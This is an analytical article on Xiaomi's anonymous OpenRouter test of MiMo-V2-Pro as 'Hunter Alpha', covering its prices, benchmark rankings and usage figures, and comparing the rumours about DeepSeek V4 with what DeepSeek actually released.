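Xiaomi charged $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for requests of up to 256,000 tokens, and twice as much for longer ones. The table compares the lower prices with Anthropic's and gives scores on two tests of how well models work in the agent framework OpenClaw. All the numbers come from Xiaomi's announcement.

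| | MiMo-V2-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $1 | $3 | $5 |
| Output, per million tokens | $3 | $15 | $25 |
| PinchBench | 81.0 | 79.2 | 81.5 |
| ClawEval | 61.5 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

In its release note for developers, Xiaomi says MiMo costs a fifth as much as Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. That is right for Sonnet's output and Opus's input, but Sonnet's input costs only three times as much as MiMo's. Most of the tokens agents use are input, so the saving over Sonnet would often be smaller than Xiaomi suggested.

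### Benchmark results and rankings

In its main launch announcement, Xiaomi says the model surpasses Claude Sonnet 4.6 at coding and approaches Opus 4.6 in general agent work. Its release note is more modest because it separates benchmark scores from the impressions of people who used the model, some of them Xiaomi's own engineers. According to the note, the model's benchmark results put it level with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and it beats Sonnet 4.6 in "overall hands-on experience".

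Xiaomi emphasized its ranking on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from its own independent tests of models. On March 18, Xiaomi wrote that MiMo-V2-Pro ranked eighth in the world and second among Chinese models. CnTechPost repeated both positions the next day. On March 20, Artificial Analysis placed the model tenth in the world, with a score of 49. It was second among the Chinese models in that comparison, one point behind Zhipu's GLM-5 and two ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The firm does not explain the change from eighth to tenth, but the scores are close enough that a new entry or a different way of counting versions of the same model could account for it.

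A third ranking measures popularity. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*, from March 23, reports that MiMo-V2-Pro was the most used model on OpenRouter in the week of its launch. Xiaomi was offering free access through the agent frameworks at the time, so this first place is weaker evidence of quality than the model's tenth place on the index.

Artificial Analysis found the model strongest on cost. Running the whole index cost $348, compared with $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6, partly because MiMo-V2-Pro used fewer tokens than similar models. It was also less likely than MiMo-V2-Flash to guess when it lacked the correct answer, with a hallucination rate of 30% compared with 48%.

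On GDPval-AA, a test of office-style tasks done by agents, MiMo-V2-Pro's rating of 1426 was higher than those of the other Chinese models in the comparison, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 1633. The test uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. On the usual scale, a gap of 207 points means that Sonnet's work would be preferred about 77% of the time:

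1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−207/400)) ≈ 0.77

This makes it harder to accept Xiaomi's claim that users of the early version "consistently reported" better results than with Sonnet 4.6 in most scenarios. Xiaomi does not say how many users it heard from or how it collected their opinions. People who chose to use a free model may also have been easier to please.

### The figure of one trillion tokens

Xiaomi said that Hunter Alpha had topped OpenRouter's daily chart on several days and handled more than a trillion tokens in total. That is far above OpenRouter's count in the first Reuters story, just over 160 billion tokens by March 15.

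The two numbers can both be right only if usage rose steeply. Hunter Alpha would have had to process about 840 billion more tokens in the three days from Monday to Wednesday, or 280 billion a day. Its average over the first five days had been 32 billion a day.

Another possible explanation is that the 160 billion tokens were Sunday's traffic alone, and Reuters mistook them for a running total. A copy of Hunter Alpha's OpenRouter page from March 13 shows 69 billion tokens, counting prompts and replies, under the heading "Total usage per day". If that was one day's traffic and usage kept growing, as Xiaomi says it did, the total would have passed 160 billion before Sunday was over.

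If the figures are daily counts, usage rose from 69 billion tokens on Friday to 160 billion on Sunday, an increase of about 45 billion a day. At that rate, the cumulative total would have passed one trillion on Wednesday, March 18, the day Xiaomi announced that figure. This is only a guess, since Reuters presented its number as a total and the March 13 copy does not show which day it covers. OpenRouter's activity page for the model later showed no daily figures, so it can't be used to check this.

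If the ratio of prompts to replies stayed as it was on March 13, Hunter Alpha generated only about 58 billion of the trillion tokens, and the rest were prompts.

### What Xiaomi did with the test

Xiaomi wrote that a week of "continuous iteration and optimization" had made MiMo-V2-Pro much better at handling long contexts and more stable when working as an agent. Hunter Alpha's listing had advertised these two abilities, and a million-token window combined with heavy use by agents would have tested both.

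Xiaomi gave no before-and-after scores and did not say what it had changed. A week is short for retraining a model of this size, so the improvements may have come from brief further training or from fixes to the software that runs the model. Xiaomi also did not say whether it had trained on users' prompts, although the listing's notice allowed the provider to use them to improve the model.

Xiaomi didn't explain in either launch text why it withheld its name. Reuters offered its own explanation, connecting the test with a general practice of using stealth launches to get unbiased feedback. In its marketing, Xiaomi pointed out that the applications sending Hunter Alpha the most requests were all coding tools, and took this as confirmation that the model was reliable in real development work. The claim would be stronger if Xiaomi had reported how many programmers kept using the model once they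 had to pay.

Xiaomi followed the anonymous test with another free period, a week of access through OpenClaw, OpenCode, Kilo Code, Blackbox and Cline. According to a notice on OpenRouter, the free trial of both new models lasted until April 2 for OpenClaw users.

### Whether Luo Fuli's time at DeepSeek explains the likeness

Xiaomi's announcement drew attention to Luo's past at DeepSeek. Luo also mentioned it on X, writing that people asked why the team moved so fast and answering, "I saw it firsthand building DeepSeek R1." Having a former DeepSeek researcher lead the work seemed a natural explanation for why Hunter Alpha had reasoned like a DeepSeek model.

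But in that remark Luo was talking about the speed of research, and did not say that Xiaomi used DeepSeek's training data, code or reasoning examples. Neither launch text mentions DeepSeek.

The documented borrowing from DeepSeek is limited. The MiMo team wrote in its report on MiMo-V2-Flash that its low-precision training setup resembled DeepSeek-V3's. Such a setup makes training cheaper, but it would not give a model a recognizable way of reasoning. Xiaomi's method for long texts differs from DeepSeek's. MiMo's sliding-window layers cover a fixed stretch of recent text, while DeepSeek Sparse Attention selects the most relevant tokens wherever they are. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* traces the later model's hybrid attention and multi-token prediction to MiMo-V2-Flash. DeepSeek-V3 had also used multi-token prediction, but users could not have seen that similarity in Hunter Alpha's replies.

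According to VentureBeat, Luo said that choices made months earlier about the model's structure gave Xiaomi an advantage when demand for agents grew. Experience at DeepSeek may have influenced those choices. It may also have influenced how the team trained the model to reason, which would be closer to what Dewhurst thought he saw. Both ideas are conjecture, since Xiaomi could have learned from DeepSeek's published work.

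### The share price

Xiaomi's Hong Kong shares rose by as much as 5.8% during trading on Thursday, March 19, Reuters reported, though they may have closed lower. In the version of the story with this figure, Reuters attributes the rise to the disclosure that Xiaomi had made Hunter Alpha.

Investors had other news to react to that day. CnTechPost reports that Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, said the company would spend more than 16 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) on AI research and investment in 2026. Goldman Sachs also published a note that kept its "buy" rating and set a target price about 14% above the market price. The bank saw the joint release of three models as a sign that Xiaomi's research was starting to produce commercial results. The rise in Xiaomi's shares therefore can't be attributed to the Hunter Alpha disclosure alone, and a launch under Xiaomi's own name might have had much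 the same effect.

### What Reuters cut from its second story

Reuters reused much of its first story in the second, including the chatbot's answers and Haouam's comment on the cost of long context windows. It removed Dewhurst's argument that the model's reasoning pointed to DeepSeek. It also removed Ozkul's conclusion that Hunter Alpha was probably not V4, keeping only his remark that the speculation was understandable.

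Cutting Dewhurst's argument made sense once Xiaomi had come forward. Trimming Ozkul's comments was less fortunate, because he had been right. Someone who read only the second story would not learn that, and could easily think he supported the DeepSeek theory. Reuters may have been making room for the news, since an analysis of who made the model no longer seemed necessary.

Other news sites repeated the shortened account. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried Ozkul's remark without his conclusion, and RTHK left him out. The technology site TechRepublic included both sides in *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz* (Jungco, 2026), which quoted Dewhurst on reasoning style and reported Ozkul's finding that the architecture did not fully match DeepSeek's known models.

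## DeepSeek V4's release in April and what it showed about the guesses

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, five weeks after Xiaomi identified Hunter Alpha. Neither of the two V4 models had exactly one trillion parameters. According to DeepSeek's announcement, *DeepSeek-V4 Preview* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. Both have a context window of one million tokens. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use and modify them. DeepSeek's model card lists both models as text-only.

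The table compares the real V4 with the rumours, Hunter Alpha's page on OpenRouter, and the Xiaomi model that Hunter Alpha turned out to be.

| | Rumoured V4 | Hunter Alpha's listing | MiMo-V2-Pro | Actual V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | Just over 1 trillion | 1.6 trillion (Pro), 284 billion (Flash) |
| Active parameters | About 32 billion | Not given | 42 billion | 49 billion (Pro), 13 billion (Flash) |
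| Context window | 1 million tokens | 1,048,576 tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Input | Text and images | Text and images | Text | Text |
| Attention design | New design for long texts, no details | Not in the description | Seven sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer | Two kinds of compressed attention in alternating layers |
| Tokenizer | No known rumour | Unclear | Unclear | DeepSeek-V3's, with a few added special tokens |
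| Knowledge cutoff | May 2025, from DeepSeek's February chatbot | Not given, but the model stated May 2025 | None from Xiaomi, May 2025 in later lists | None on DeepSeek's model card |

### Size and context window

The rumours were right about the million-token window, which DeepSeek made the default on all its official services. But a window that size was not enough to identify a model as V4, since MiMo-V2-Pro and NVIDIA's much smaller Nemotron 3 Super had one too. A model can accept a very long text without using all of it well. Hugging Face's article *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro's accuracy on a test of finding eight details in a long text stayed above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but fell to 0.59 at a million.

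The rumoured parameter count for V4 had been the strongest reason to connect it with Hunter Alpha, and it was wrong. The description "trillion-parameter" was loosely right for V4-Pro, but the precise figures in circulation, 1 trillion total and 32 billion active, were both more than a third too low. Hunter Alpha's listing exactly matched these rumoured figures, not those of the released V4. If the listing was accurate, the model's size was evidence against DeepSeek being the developer, but outsiders had no way to know this in March.

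### Images, architecture and coding

The multimodal rumour was also wrong about the April release, because V4 could not read images. Hunter Alpha's image input had seemed to fit V4. In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek wrote that it was still working on multimodal capabilities.

DeepSeek's research papers were a better but incomplete guide to V4's design. V4 uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections with the same fourfold widening as the December paper. It does not use Engram, the table of stored information that some people expected to be central to the model. Digital Applied, a company that sells website audits, had told readers that Engram would be the basis of V4's long context. V4's technical report cites the Engram paper only as a direction for future work.

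V4 instead handles long texts by compressing the data it stores about earlier tokens, using two methods in alternating layers. Compressed sparse attention merges the data for every four tokens into one entry, then selects the most relevant entries, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro. Heavily compressed attention merges the data for every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. With a million tokens, a sparse layer selects from about 250,000 entries, while a heavily compressed layer uses all of its roughly 7,800. Both also use uncompressed data for the most recent 128 tokens.

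DeepSeek estimates that at this length V4-Pro uses 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for stored data. MiMo-V2-Pro saves memory differently, by keeping data about every token in only one layer in eight. People testing Hunter Alpha saw only its replies, so they could not have used this difference to identify it.

The Information's sources had described V4 as better at coding than existing Claude and GPT models. DeepSeek's own results partly support this. At its highest reasoning setting, V4-Pro was rated 3206 on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, compared with 3168 for GPT-5.4. But it passed 67% of 30 tasks from DeepSeek's engineers, about one task fewer than Claude Opus 4.5, which passed 70%. It scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, below the fabricated 83.7% that had circulated before the release.

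The complaint that Hunter Alpha was weak at mathematics was a minor clue that correctly suggested it was not DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek's Hugging Face page for V4-Pro lists a score of 95.2% on problems from the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, but Hunter Alpha's testers published no scores to compare with it.

Hunter Alpha's focus on agents didn't distinguish it from V4 either. Its listing had mentioned the agent framework OpenClaw, and DeepSeek also advertised V4's integration with OpenClaw.

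### What a token-count test could have ruled out

V4 kept DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer. According to the technical report, DeepSeek added a few special tokens and left the vocabulary at about 128,000 entries. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), a page about the August version, gives the exact size as 129,280. Ordinary text should therefore produce the same number of tokens in V3 and V4.

Programmers could therefore have tested the DeepSeek theory in March. V3's public tokenizer would have worked for V4 too, so a clear mismatch with Hunter Alpha's token counts on ordinary text would have ruled out V4. The same mismatch would also have ruled out another company's modified copy of V3 or V3.2, as long as that company had kept the vocabulary.

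The technical report shows that DeepSeek did not change its tokenizer for V4, but it came out in April, after the speculation about Hunter Alpha. It also isn't certain that Hunter Alpha's token counts would have differed from DeepSeek's, since that depends on the tokenizer Xiaomi used in March. The later Ox Alpha measurements suggest that they would have, because MiMo's and DeepSeek's counts differed in those tests.

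The added special tokens could in principle have distinguished V4 from V3, because V4's tokenizer counts each of them as one token, while V3's would presumably split each into several. But in March, outsiders could not know which ones DeepSeek would add.

V4's tokenizer also makes Umur Ozkul's analysis look stronger. If his "token-related behaviour" meant how the model split text, his comparison with DeepSeek's existing models was sound, because V4 splits ordinary text the same way V3 did. His architectural evidence remains weaker, since V4's attention design differs from V3.2's.

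### The knowledge cutoff and reasoning style

V4's release did not settle whether the May 2025 cutoff had been a useful clue. DeepSeek's model card gives no cutoff for V4, so the model's actual cutoff may differ from the date the February chatbot gave. Because the weights are public, researchers can measure where V4's knowledge ends.

Daniel Dewhurst had relied on Hunter Alpha's chain of thought. Another difficulty with that approach is that V3.2's reasoning was not a sure guide to V4's, because DeepSeek had changed its training. In one of the last stages of V3.2's training, a single model had practised many kinds of task. DeepSeek replaced that stage for V4. It trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then had one model write its own answers and learn to match the specialists' word choices on them, a method called on-policy distillation. The specialists came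 from an adapted version of V3.2's training, so V4 may still have kept some of the older model's habits.

V4's reasoning also depends on its settings. It can answer without a chain of thought, reason at length, or reason with maximum effort. For maximum effort, DeepSeek adds an instruction to the system prompt to break the problem down fully and test its logic. A tester would therefore have needed to compare Hunter Alpha with a DeepSeek model at a similar setting.

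### How DeepSeek tested V4 before release

DeepSeek's known public tests took place on its own website and app. The press later called February's million-token update a test version of V4, but the chatbot had said it probably wasn't. The "V4 Lite" update to the website on March 9 remains unconfirmed.

On April 7, a programmer on the Chinese social network Weibo posted a screenshot of a test interface with Fast, Expert and Vision modes, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 may launch this month* (2026). The next day, DeepSeek added a quick mode and an expert mode to its website. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek feature update sparks anticipation for V4 model* (2026) reported widespread speculation that expert mode was running a lightweight test version of V4.

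DeepSeek invited users on April 24 to try V4 through "Expert Mode / Instant Mode", so the April 8 change was probably preparation for the launch. But V4 may not have been running yet, since DeepSeek could have introduced the new interface with an older model and switched to V4 later. CnTechPost also suggested a reason unrelated to testing, which was that separate modes would let DeepSeek limit demand on its computers. DeepSeek's service had been down for nearly 12 hours in late March.

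TechNode took a leaked screenshot of a Vision mode in DeepSeek's own interface as confirmation that V4 would be multimodal, but the models released in April handled only text. The website's quick mode could recognize text in uploaded images, but that does not require a language model that understands pictures.

The release timing leaked more accurately. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* relayed a Chinese report that DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng had told staff to expect V4 in late April.

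DeepSeek also surveyed 85 of its own developers and researchers who used V4-Pro for agentic coding in their daily work. When asked whether the model was ready to be their main coding model, 52% said yes and another 39% leaned toward yes. They also reported that it made trivial mistakes, misread prompts and sometimes overthought. The survey gave DeepSeek some of the feedback a company might seek from programmers on OpenRouter, although DeepSeek's employees were not neutral.

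Neither these April accounts nor DeepSeek's launch announcement mentions an anonymous test of V4 on an outside platform, though DeepSeek could still have run one without acknowledging it. DeepSeek ended the announcement by asking people to rely only on its official accounts for news about the company, but did not mention Hunter Alpha.

### Later MiMo and DeepSeek models

Xiaomi released the weights of MiMo-V2.5 in April and then spent nearly half a year studying how far it could scale up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Luo Fuli described this work on September 17, according to IT之家's *小米直播训练MiMo-V2.6模型，罗福莉称沉寂半年钻研一件事* (2026) ("Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6's training, and Luo Fuli says the team spent a quiet half-year on one question"). In each training step, MiMo-V2.6 made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks and processed about 2 billion tokens, or roughly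 80,000 per attempt. A public page showed the training live, along with its cost so far, which was more than $1.25 million.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro came out on September 21. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reported that it scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the highest of any model with public weights at the time. MiMo-V2-Pro scored 49 in March, but the index now uses a different scoring method, so the two scores are not comparable. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the Pro and Flash versions as natively multimodal. Xiaomi shut down the two MiMo-V2.5 models on October 21, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi retires MiMo-V2.5 models as API service shifts to multimodal replacements* (2026). Luo has said that MiMo-V3 will have a new architecture meant to make long contexts cheaper (TechNode, *Xiaomi’s MiMo-V3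 to adopt new architecture as HySparse2 cuts long-context costs*, 2026).

DeepSeek took V4-Pro out of preview on August 13, and *DeepSeek-V4-Pro GA Release* (2026) reports major upgrades for agents. On August 21, the company released an experimental version of V4-Flash with vision. On September 10, it released V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them per token to read input and 16 billion to write output. *Introducing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) says the model has "native visual understanding", meaning it can interpret images. Nothing in that announcement matches the Financial Times report that V4 would generate pictures and video.

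DeepSeek considered V4.1-Flash better than V4-Pro and began to phase out the older model less than five months after its preview. As of late November, the newest model on DeepSeek's release list was an October 17 update to V4.1-Flash.

By then people were already guessing about the next release. On November 8, 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) ("The long-awaited big one is finally here") reported that V4.1-Pro was in secret testing. Its main evidence came from a developer who found that the current "V4 Pro" passed 32 of 50 tasks, up from 24 for the August version. But DeepSeek had announced that from September 14 it would route all V4-Pro API requests to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro launched. If the developer used the API, the improvement may have come from V4.1-Flash, which was already public.
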